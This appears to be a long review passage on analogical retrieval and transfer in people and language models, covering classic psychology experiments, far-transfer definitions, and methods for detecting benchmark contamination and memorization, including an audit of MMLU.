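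Even similar characters and objects alone prompted recall more often than an analogy did. In a third experiment, Gentner and colleagues wrote stories that shared only characters and objects with the originals. One original was about two small countries and a warlike neighbor, and the new story was about three countries competing for tourists. Participants recalled 17% of the originals after reading such stories, compared with 7% after reading analogies.

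The participants might have forgotten the causes over the week. To check this, the researchers showed people two new versions with similar characters and asked which better matched the story they had read. People chose the one with the same causes 82% of the time, so they had stored the causes. When both versions had unfamiliar characters, they chose correctly only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. A story about countries and computers did not remind people of the causes they had stored.

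### A two-stage model of retrieval

Comparing the full structure of a new problem with every memory would take too much work. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC* ("many are called but few are chosen"), propose that people first make a quick, crude selection and then compare only the few cases that pass.

In the quick stage, the program reduces each story to a list of how often each object, attribute and relation occurs. It ignores who did what to whom. To compare two stories, it multiplies the two counts for each item and adds up the results:

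score = Σ (count in new story × count in stored story)

Suppose someone who remembers the fatal eagle story and the peaceful computer story now reads about Karla. With simplified counts, the scores are as follows.

| Item | Karla (new) | Fatal eagle story (stored) | Peaceful computer story (stored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hunter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Country | 0 | 0 | 2 |
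| Computers | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score against Karla** | | **13** | **7** |

The program keeps the best match and everything within 10% of its score. The cutoff here is 11.7, so only the eagle story passes. The slow stage then uses the structure-mapping engine, which pairs the parts of two cases, to compare their structures. The eagle story scores poorly because the gift comes before the attack instead of after it. The computer story would have scored well, but it didn't reach this stage.

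The model also explains why people sometimes think of distant analogies. If the person had never read the eagle story, the computer story might have had the highest score in memory and passed the quick stage. That stage works best when surface and structure go together, as they usually do. For example, a bicycle normally brings another bicycle to mind, and knowledge about one usually applies to the other.

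When Gentner and colleagues ran the program on a memory of 36 stories, it retrieved the four kinds of match in the same order of frequency as people did. This is only modest support, because the researchers designed the program with these results in mind. They also translated the stories into its notation by hand, which is open to the same objection critics raised against the structure-mapping engine.

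### Goals, expertise and natural settings

In other experiments, structure played a larger role in retrieval. Holyoak and Koh gave people one of four versions of the light-bulb story and then the radiation problem. As Gentner and colleagues summarize the results, surface and structural similarity had about equal effects on whether people thought of the story, but only structural similarity affected whether they could apply it.

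Differences between the tasks may explain part of this disagreement. Gentner and colleagues asked people to write down anything that came to mind, whereas people with a problem to solve may reject a useless memory before they mention it. Gentner and colleagues argue that experiments with problems therefore measure retrieval together with later steps and understate the effect of surface similarity. That is a fair point about memory, but the combined measure is more useful for predicting whether someone will solve a problem, because a real solver also has a goal and can discard bad ideas.

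Surface similarity still matters when people have a goal. Mark Keane found in 1988 that people working on the radiation problem retrieved a story about a surgeon much more often than the one about the general, although they could apply either equally well.

Expertise helps, perhaps mostly after retrieval. In a 1988 study by Laura Novick, expert and novice mathematicians both often began with an earlier problem that only looked similar, but the experts rejected it sooner. Forbus and colleagues also cite studies in which structural similarity improved retrieval, especially when people were experts or had studied the original material intensively.

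The strongest challenge comes from outside the laboratory. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar (2001) collected analogies from newspaper coverage of Quebec's referendum on independence and found that most drew on subjects other than politics. People evidently can find distant cases when they choose material they know well. But Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* that such observations record only the analogies people used. They cannot show whether better ones were available. A politician who compares a referendum to a divorce also wants to persuade voters, which is a different task from finding a case that solves a problem. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of how often people miss a useful case, but the newspaper study shows that distant retrieval is not always rare.

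### Testing GPT-4 with and without a hint

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) uses Gick and Holyoak's experiments to defend AI against its critics. It argues that people are often surprisingly bad at spontaneous analogy, so critics who demand it of machines are setting an exceptionally high standard. The argument is sound about the average person, but it doesn't show how well models do.

Puranam and colleagues gave the same test to 199 business students and to OpenAI's GPT-4 as of September 2024. Each student and each run of the model read and summarized two stories. In one, a doctor treats a tumor with several beams from different angles. In the other, shipwrecked sailors say that dolphins pushed them to safety, but the dolphins push people in all directions, and only the sailors who reached an island lived to tell the story. The second story illustrates survivorship bias, the error of drawing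 conclusions only from the cases that survived.

The students and the model then worked on one of two business problems. In one, a factory needs more supplies than any single route into the city can carry. The solution is to split the supplies among several routes, as in the story about the beams. In the other, a company makes a training program compulsory after a successful voluntary trial, and productivity falls. The explanation is that the trial counted only the people who chose to stay to the end, as in the story about the sailors. After a first attempt, everyone received a hint that one of the stories could help.

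On the factory problem, GPT-4 found the expected solution in 1 of 15 runs without the hint and in all 15 with it. This looks like an extreme version of Gick and Holyoak's result. The students' success rate on the same problem rose only from 6.3% to 8.7% with the hint. On the training problem, their rate rose from 20.3% to 37%, while GPT-4 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs even without the hint.

GPT-4 did not mention the dolphin story in any of those 14 successes. It probably did not need the story, because survivorship bias is well known and a large model's training data contains many examples of it. A correct answer therefore does not show that a solver used the case the experimenter supplied.

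Puranam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is good at retrieving analogies and poor at choosing among them, but their results only weakly support the first half of this claim. Without a hint, GPT-4 cited neither story in any run. With the hint, it cited the right story in all 30 runs, but it also cited the wrong one in 29 of them. A program that always named both stories would have done about as well. The students cited the right story in 33% of cases and the wrong one in 13%, so they missed many analogies but did tell the stories apart.

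GPT-4 had also just summarized both stories, which were still in its prompt, so the experiment did not test retrieval from training. GPT-3 had also needed a reminder to use the fortress story when Webb and colleagues added irrelevant stories. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The most direct evidence on retrieval from training comes from experiments with facts.

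### Facts learned in training and facts in the prompt

Researchers can control what a model has learned by fine-tuning it (training it further) on texts they have invented. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One set of texts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model each of these descriptions and checked which of several names it assigned the highest probability.

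After fine-tuning, the model was almost never right. When the researchers instead put all the training texts in the prompt, the same model was right nearly every time. The score after fine-tuning was worse than guessing because the model was always biased toward the names it had learned to produce after a description. The low score therefore reflects this bias as well as an inability to use a fact in reverse.

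The gap was smaller in other tests. When the invented facts belonged to a large, consistent body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, the fine-tuned model reversed some of them. It may have done this indirectly, by using other facts. For example, if a text mentions that eagles have wings, a model can associate eagles with birds without reversing the sentence "birds include eagles". On the hardest questions, about categories for which the training texts gave only one fact, including the texts in the prompt hardly helped.

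Lampinen and colleagues largely fixed the problem by giving a model the facts in its prompt, having it write out reversals and other conclusions, and adding these to the fine-tuning texts. The fine-tuned model often did as well as one with the texts in its prompt, or better. But someone has to decide in advance which kinds of conclusion to write out.

A later paper by several of the same researchers connects these failures to old experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to what they needed. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability when they learn by updating their weights.

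Their clearest test uses 4,096 codebooks, which are lists that assign a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Small models learned the lists and practiced encoding messages with them. For some codebooks, the researchers left some symbols out of the practice messages but kept them in the list. The models could recite the full list, and they could encode the missing symbols when the list was in the prompt. When the list wasn't in the prompt, they almost always failed on those symbols, even though they had learned both the entries and the procedure.

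When Lampinen and colleagues put the right training document back in the prompt, along with a few irrelevant ones, the models succeeded. The researchers call this setup oracle retrieval because the experimenter chooses the document. The models also needed training examples that showed how to use information in a prompt. Without these, success on the codebooks was about 6%. The setup shows what a model could do if it had the right memory, but not how it would find that memory. The models were also small and trained from scratch on artificial data, so the experiment identifies a weakness of this kind of learning but doesn't measure its size in current commercial models.

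### Combining facts from different documents

Models can sometimes combine facts that never appeared together in training. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the facts are not in the prompt. In a 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, some training documents stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and others stated that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model to reply as Latent AI's assistant, it could answer in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language.

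This seems to contradict the claim that models lack latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations from Latent AI to Pangolin to German may be enough to give the answer, and that success rates in such experiments are usually low. They leave open where the boundary between the two kinds of result lies.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) asked open models questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", which require a model to find the director and then the director's birth year. The researchers used only chains of facts that each model could recall one at a time, and they turned off written reasoning so that the model had to answer at once. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-fact questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more facts.

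When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, all three models answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of the three-fact questions correctly. Here too, accuracy fell on longer chains, and at six facts Kimi scored 29% and the other two did no better than guessing. The models did best on these long chains, scoring between 36% and 71%, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory.

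However, a model can't always use the information in its prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The three models could almost always name a direct neighbor of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in smaller models. They could give a person's birth year nearly every time when it took one step, but when they had to go through another person born in the same year, most did little better than guessing. Only models with 8 billion parameters and the standard Transformer design reached about 50%.

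Research on models' internal states suggests that models can fail even when retrieval succeeds. According to a summary in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the linking fact, such as the name of the director, but their later layers do not use it. We therefore can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model failed to retrieve the fact or retrieved it and didn't use it.

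### Recalling more by writing first

Most of these failures occurred when the model had to answer immediately. Current flagship models usually write out some reasoning first. Once a model has written that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, his name is in the text it is working from, and it has only one more fact to recall.

Writing out reasoning also helps with questions that need just one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning lets models give correct answers they would otherwise almost never reach. It attributes this to the extra computation that the added tokens provide, whatever their content, and to the related facts the model writes down, which lead it to the answer. If the model invents one of those facts, its answer is more likely to be false.

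*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the view that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already encoded. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts in models built for it, but only 5% to 15% of the facts those models had not encoded. Leading models had to reason first to recall 10% to 20% of the facts, so a test without reasoning would wrongly count those facts as missing.

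*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares answers with and without a cue to think step by step, and concludes that by default models do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Further training with rewards for correct answers improved their recall. Like Gick and Holyoak's hint, the cue makes stored knowledge easier to reach without giving any information about the answer.

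### Where the comparison with people fails

In the experiments with both people and models, the solver has the knowledge but does not use it, then succeeds after some help. Gick and Holyoak's students received a one-sentence hint and still had to recall the story themselves, whereas the model in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues received the text. This is closer to handing a student the story again, and it leaves out the recall that the hint was meant to test.

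People and models also fail for different reasons. People miss a useful case mainly because it looks different from the problem. A model that learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" in training may fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even though the two look almost exactly alike. This failure depends on the direction in which the model learned the fact, a difference that a person who remembered the sentence would hardly notice.

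Finding a fact is also easier in one way than finding a distant base case. In a chain of facts, each answer supplies a name that leads to the next, as *Jaws* leads to Spielberg. The radiation problem doesn't mention a general or a fortress. A model's score on chains of facts therefore can't be used to estimate how often it would think of an unfamiliar solution from another field. The fortress story is too famous to be a good test of this, because a model may link it to the radiation problem as easily as it links a film with its director.

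Finally, an experimenter can ask people what came to mind. Their reports are imperfect, but in Gick and Holyoak's second memory experiment, six of the seven students who read the story first and solved the problem without a hint said they had used the story. GPT-4 named both stories almost every time somebody suggested that one might help, so its reports were very weak evidence of how it had reached its answers.

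## What near and far transfer mean for a language model

In the retrieval experiments, a story about a fortress is assumed to be far from a problem about a tumor. Few people would dispute this, but anyone testing a language model also has to classify less obvious examples. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what counts as far transfer and whether it happens at all.

### Shared elements and the case against far transfer

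In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that challenged a common belief among teachers that hard subjects such as Latin train the mind in general. In one experiment, people practiced estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. For all but one of them, the practice helped less with other shapes than with rectangles. The learning could be even narrower. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth found too many such jumps for chance to explain them all.

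They concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks share identical elements. Somebody who can estimate the areas of rectangles might estimate a triangle's area by thinking of a rectangle of about the same size, and that idea is the shared element. A habit of correcting for guesses that tend to be too low is also a shared element. The theory is hard to refute because almost anything can count as an element.

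Charles Judd's dart experiment, published in 1908, tested whether a principle can carry over to a changed task. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes two groups of children who threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. One group had heard an explanation of how water bends light and makes the target appear to be elsewhere. The two groups did equally well at that depth, but when the experimenters moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, the group that had heard the explanation did much better.

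In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs. He gave little weight to experiments where the researcher tells people to use the earlier material. By that standard, the success of 11 of 12 students on the radiation problem after Gick and Holyoak's hint would not count as evidence of transfer. Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behavior in a new situation. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, call this definition too narrow. Under it, adults who compare prices in a shop without using school arithmetic have failed to transfer what they learned, even if they have found a better method.

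Some of the pessimism also concerns a different kind of transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, use studying algebra to improve one's Chinese as an example of far transfer, and they doubt that such effects are reliable. Solutions from algebra don't answer questions in Chinese, so the training would have to raise some general ability. Studies of brain training provide little evidence about carrying over one particular solution, as a doctor does when borrowing a military commander's plan.

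### Nine dimensions of distance

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that the dispute had made little progress because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". They replace the single word "far" with nine dimensions. The first three in the table describe the content that carries over, and the other six describe the context. The last column applies the dimensions to Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the three stories.

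| Dimension | What can vary | Fortress story to radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | From a fixed procedure to a general principle | A plan, told through one story |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or choice of approach | Choice of approach |
| Memory demands | From carrying out a given method to recalling it unaided | High without the hint, lower with it |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | War to medicine |
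| Physical context | The place | Same setting |
| Temporal context | The delay | Minutes |
| Functional context | The purpose, such as schoolwork or daily life | A memory test, then a puzzle |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Alone both times |
| Modality | Lecture, text, conversation and so on | Text both times |

The experiment is a famous example of far transfer, but it is clearly far only in knowledge domain. The hint changed only the memory demands, and the success rate was 20% without it and 92% with it. An average over the two groups would be far from either group's rate, which illustrates why Barnett and Ceci reject a single effect size for far transfer.

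The scheme still leaves room for argument about any one dimension. *Transfer*, a 2020 review for biology teachers, uses it to explain two experiments with opposite results. In Andrew Butler's 2010 experiment, students applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new design for airplanes. In a 2014 experiment by Wooldridge and colleagues, students failed to transfer between two concepts in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review calls the first case relatively near and the second much farther in the knowledge domain.

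Bats and airplanes belong to different subjects, but their wings share a structure, so an answer about one helps with the other. Two questions about evolution can share a topic and still have unrelated answers, which leaves students nothing to transfer. Most people would still rank the evolution questions as the closer pair because they share a subject. A definition of transfer therefore has to require a shared structure before it measures distance. The tester also has to fix the distance in advance, because otherwise any failure could be blamed on the distance being too great.

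### Which dimensions apply to a model

*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) proposes applying Barnett and Ceci's scheme to AI systems and measuring how quickly performance falls as transfer distance grows. Applying the scheme requires deciding which of its nine dimensions have a counterpart in a model.

Physical and social context mean almost nothing for a language model, because it doesn't study in a particular place or with other people. The delay between learning and testing also means little, because a model's weights don't change with time alone, although further training can weaken what it learned earlier.

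For a language model, knowledge domain still means the field of the problem. Modality becomes format, such as multiple choice, free text or computer code. Most of the functional context also becomes format, as when a textbook exercise is rewritten as a request from a user who supplies files and tools. Memory demands depend on whether the prompt contains the base case, a hint or neither.

Testing a model also requires two measures that the scheme does not treat as separate dimensions. One is the change in wording, because a model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can fail on the same fact in reverse. The other is how many steps of the known solution have to change. In the broken light bulb problem, replacing ultrasound with lasers changes one step. A lab with only one laser has to spread the beam and refocus it, which changes more steps. The count depends on how finely the tester divides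 a solution into steps, so it is only useful for comparing problems divided in the same way.

### Distance from the training data

Definitions of near and far transfer in humans depend on a curriculum. The National Research Council describes an older convention in which transfer between very similar school tasks is near and transfer from school to life outside it is far. *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), a review of psychology for education, repeats the usual inference that near transfer is evidence of retention and far transfer is evidence of conceptual understanding. That inference is reasonable when a teacher knows what the students have studied.

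A language model has not followed a course of study, so the distance of a transfer depends on what the model has read. War and medicine are very different subjects, but the fortress story and the radiation problem are almost no distance apart for a model that has read them side by side. A routine exercise from a small trade might be far from everything the model has read.

The relevant distance is therefore the one to the closest useful case in the training data:

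d(t) = the smallest c(x, t) among all cases x in the training data

Here t is the test problem, and c(x, t) is how much the solution of x must change to become a solution of t. Cases that share no structure with t don't count.

Measuring c is the difficult part. Counting shared words misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared test items with training texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar content. Among the closest matches, the share of true duplicates rose with similarity, but it was only 60% to 85% even for similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The researchers therefore had a language model judge each pair.

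The researchers count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list, but one calls itself on each inner list and the other keeps a stack of lists to work through. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that the researchers had labeled exact or equivalent. On problems from the programming site CodeForces, however, it missed 30.4% of the pairs in which one task was only a part of the other. Even with access to the training text, it can be hard to tell whether learning to solve one problem is enough to solve another.

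Testers usually don't have access to a model's training data. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to ensure that a new benchmark is entirely uncontaminated, because many companies do not disclose the details of their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and searched everything from the later stages of training but only 1% of the much larger first stage. If such a sample is random, a text that occurs ten times in the first stage has about a 90% chance of being missed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A search can therefore confirm that a near case exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none does.

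The breadth of the training data causes a separate problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that it is hard to define inputs that are truly outside the training data of a very large model. Its solution was to train a small model from scratch on simple stories and then add typos to its inputs, since those stories should not contain any. The distance from the training data is known in that setup, but a typo is a small step compared with going from a problem about a general to one about a doctor. If a commercial model's training data contain a near case for almost every published problem, published problems cannot show whether the model can do far transfer.

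### Working definitions

| Kind | Closest useful case in the training data | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The same item with its answer | Reproduces the stored answer in the same or nearly the same words |
| Near transfer | A variant from the same field, with a semantic duplicate as the limiting case | Adapts the wording, the numbers or some of the steps |
| Far transfer | A case from another field with the same structure and little of the surface | Retrieves the case, maps its parts and builds the new solution |

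The last column describes what happens inside the model, but the tester normally sees only an answer. The safe rule is to assume that a correct answer involved the least transfer that the training data allow. If the data contain a semantic duplicate of the question, a correct answer is not evidence that the model used a distant analogy. The model may still have used one, so the rule will sometimes miss real far transfer.

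The lack of a near case doesn't prove far transfer, because a model can solve a problem without drawing on any base case, for instance by trying every option.

"The same field" has no exact meaning, so testers should state where they drew the line between near and far transfer. *Transfer* gives the example of plant biochemistry, which is fairly near to biodiversity and much farther from climate policy.

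### Four hard cases

A model may be trained on a test question in French and then tested on it in English. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that training models on translated test questions raised their scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in English, by 5% to 10%. The effect was stronger for European languages than for Asian ones. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that four open models all scored higher on English test questions after training on Arabic translations of them.

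The translation is a semantic duplicate, so this isn't far transfer. Calling it near transfer instead of verbatim recall is a convention, but near transfer is the better label because the model has to connect two texts that share almost no words. The argument for calling it recall is that in a multiple-choice test the correct letter may be the same in both languages, and a model could have stored just the letter.

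Giving a problem new numbers often leaves the method unchanged, and solving it is then clearly near transfer. But new numbers can also change which method works best. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about how many five-letter words can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. The paper's hint is to split the count by the number of c's. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, so the total is 130.

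The task in the paired test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. For n = 5, that means four copies of each letter. Going case by case still works, but subtraction is quicker. Unlimited copies would give 3⁵ = 243 words, and only the three that repeat one letter five times are impossible, which leaves 240.

Sun and colleagues call this a "transformative" problem and distinguish it from problems that need the same method on a larger scale, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure instead of an 8-sided one. Both kinds are near transfer under the working definitions because the field stays the same. Classifying the transformative problem this way is a convention, and a test should report such items separately.

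A model might use survivorship bias, a standard topic in statistics, to explain why old clocks seem better made than new ones (owners threw the bad ones away long ago). This is clearly near transfer if the training data include a worked example about clocks. Otherwise, the model has to recognize a familiar structure in an unfamiliar setting, which resembles far transfer.

However, the textbook has already separated the principle from the details of any one case, so the model does not have to. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* reports Barnett and Ceci's view that transfer is most likely from a deep general principle to a specific task. A reasonable convention is to call success that starts from the textbook far transfer when the data contain no example from the new field, but to treat it as weaker evidence than success that starts from a single distant case.

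**A solution that combines two known skills.** Another problem in *OMEGA* is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. A model may have learned to find common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, to factor polynomials. The first polynomial factors as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second as (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) cites the philosopher Margaret Boden's term "combinational creativity", which means making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) finds that this ability overlaps with, but differs from, the recombination of known parts and rules that language researchers usually test.

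The answer is clearly not verbatim recall, and neither half is a semantic duplicate, because neither solves the problem alone. Whether to call it near or far transfer is again a matter of convention, and the simplest convention is to go by the more distant half. Here both halves come from algebra and arithmetic, so this is near transfer. If a doctor with one ray machine combined the general's plan with a device for refocusing beams, that would be far transfer, because half of the solution comes from a war.

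Near transfer can still be hard. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on such skills separately, the models improved only a little on problems that combined them. The researchers controlled only this last round of training, so the models may have been trained on similar combinations before.

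## Verbatim recall and how it is detected

A model can recall an answer word for word only if it has memorized that answer, so testers need to find out whether a model has memorized a given test item. Researchers use two main definitions of memorization, and the same text can count as memorized under one but not the other.

### What counts as memorized

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the words that precede it in the training data. In the paper's test, the model always outputs its most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

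Carlini and colleagues mostly tested passages of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters reproduced about 40% of them. The rate for all the training data would be much lower, because the researchers deliberately picked many passages that occur often in it. They gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model of similar size with different training data, and it completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A model can evidently get some passages right because they are predictable.

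The result also depends on the prompt. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the passages when the prompt was 50 tokens long and 65% when it was 450. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but gave 799 digits when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". Some researchers call a passage "discoverable" if the tester needs its real opening words to make the model reproduce it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) uses "extractable" only for text that an attacker could obtain without having the training data.

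Counterfactual memorization is about what difference an item made to the model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the expected performance on an item when it was in the training set, minus the expected performance when it was not:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here x is the item, S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is that model's performance on x. E is the average over many such models.

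Suppose a lab trains eight small models and includes the laser version of the broken light bulb puzzle, with its solution, in the training data of four. M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three of the four models trained on the puzzle solve it, and so does one of the other four. The score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, so having the puzzle in training raised the success rate by 50 percentage points. Now suppose all eight training sets also contain the ultrasound version, and three models in each group solve the laser version. The score is then 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, even if some of the models can recite the laser solution.

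Zhang and colleagues found this effect in real data. They trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three collections of text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. A news report about a student's suspension had a counterfactual score of 0.28. Notices about stock options, which differed mainly in the company and the prices, scored about 0.04. A famous poem would likewise be easy to extract but score near zero, because removing one copy leaves many others.

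The counterfactual definition is closer to what testers want to know, which is how much of a score comes from having seen the test. But to apply it to a popular benchmark, a lab would have to remove every copy of a question from the training data and then retrain. Carlini and colleagues call the method impractical for large models because it takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, so testers of commercial models have to rely on indirect methods.

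### Four ways to look for a stored test item

**Overlap of word sequences.** If the training data are public, a tester can search them for runs of words from the test item. *OLMoTrace* (2025) instead searches trillions of tokens of training data for runs of words from the model's output. When the model OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the tool found some of the solution's arithmetic word for word in the training data. A match doesn't prove that the model used the text, and models rarely reproduce passages that occur only a few times in the training data. The search also misses passages that say the same thing in different words.

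**Membership inference.** This method uses the model's behavior to infer whether a text was in its training data. One sign is an unusually high probability for the exact wording, but "unusually" needs a standard of comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the suspect text with N similar texts that cannot have been in the training data:

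p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If one of 99 unseen texts scores as high as the suspect text, p = 2/100 = 0.02, meaning that an unseen text of the same kind would score this high at most 2% of the time. The calculation is less reliable the less the unseen texts resemble the suspect text. A high p isn't evidence that the text was absent from the training data, since the model may not have memorized it or may need a different prompt to produce it.

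**Guessing a masked answer option.** The tester shows the model a multiple-choice question, tells it the correct answer, hides one of the wrong options and asks for its exact wording. Knowing the subject should be little help with this, but sometimes it is enough. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question from the large multiple-choice exam MMLU that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and one of the wrong options is "equivocation". A model that knows the common fallacies could guess that option without having seen the question. The method also misses models that have memorized a question and its answer but not the wrong options.

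**Items from before and after the training cutoff.** A model can't have memorized a text that didn't exist when its training data were collected. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the cutoff of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did for 7.5% of the older passages and 1.8% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was just good prediction. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens instead, it succeeded on 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

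New texts often contain old ones, so when Cooper and colleagues used the recent novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as unseen text, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A new exam question can similarly reuse an old one. Accuracy on old and new questions may also differ because the new ones are harder or easier. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* that some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, keep drawing on recent sources to limit contamination. Each set of questions is still new only for models whose cutoff came before it.

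### An audit of MMLU with several methods

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied several methods to MMLU and six models from 2024 and 2025. They sampled nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched the web for each one. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions, including 18.1% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and six of the nine in philosophy.

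These figures show which questions are easy to find online, not which ones were in the models' training data. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised scores by about four percentage points. They did not measure this effect but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

For each of another 100 questions, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and a version that described the key terms without naming them. For all 513 questions in the first sample, the researchers also had the models guess a masked wrong option and a masked word from the question.

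| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect | Wrong option guessed exactly | Missing word guessed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 13.1% | 54.3% |
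| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 57.8% |

Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Some of this drop may be due to memorized wording, but a rewritten question can also be less clear, and an indirect description adds a step. The study did not apply the same rewriting to questions the models had never seen, which would have shown how much of the drop the rewriting itself causes.

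Reddy and Karmakar count a question as contaminated for a model if the model guessed the missing word or got at least half of the masked option's words right. By this standard, the average model had memorized 72.5% of the questions. The test does not justify a figure nearly that high. The researchers compare the guesses with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but people can often fill in a missing word in a sentence they have never read, and language models are trained to predict words. Exact guesses of a wrong option are better evidence, but they also need to be compared with guesses on new questions.

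The DeepSeek-R1 results look like a fault in the scoring. R1's accuracy was 29.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is implausible for a strong reasoning model. It also never filled in a missing word correctly. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that R1 stored the meaning of the questions without their wording. A simpler explanation is that R1 writes at length before it answers and the scoring did not pick out its answers correctly.

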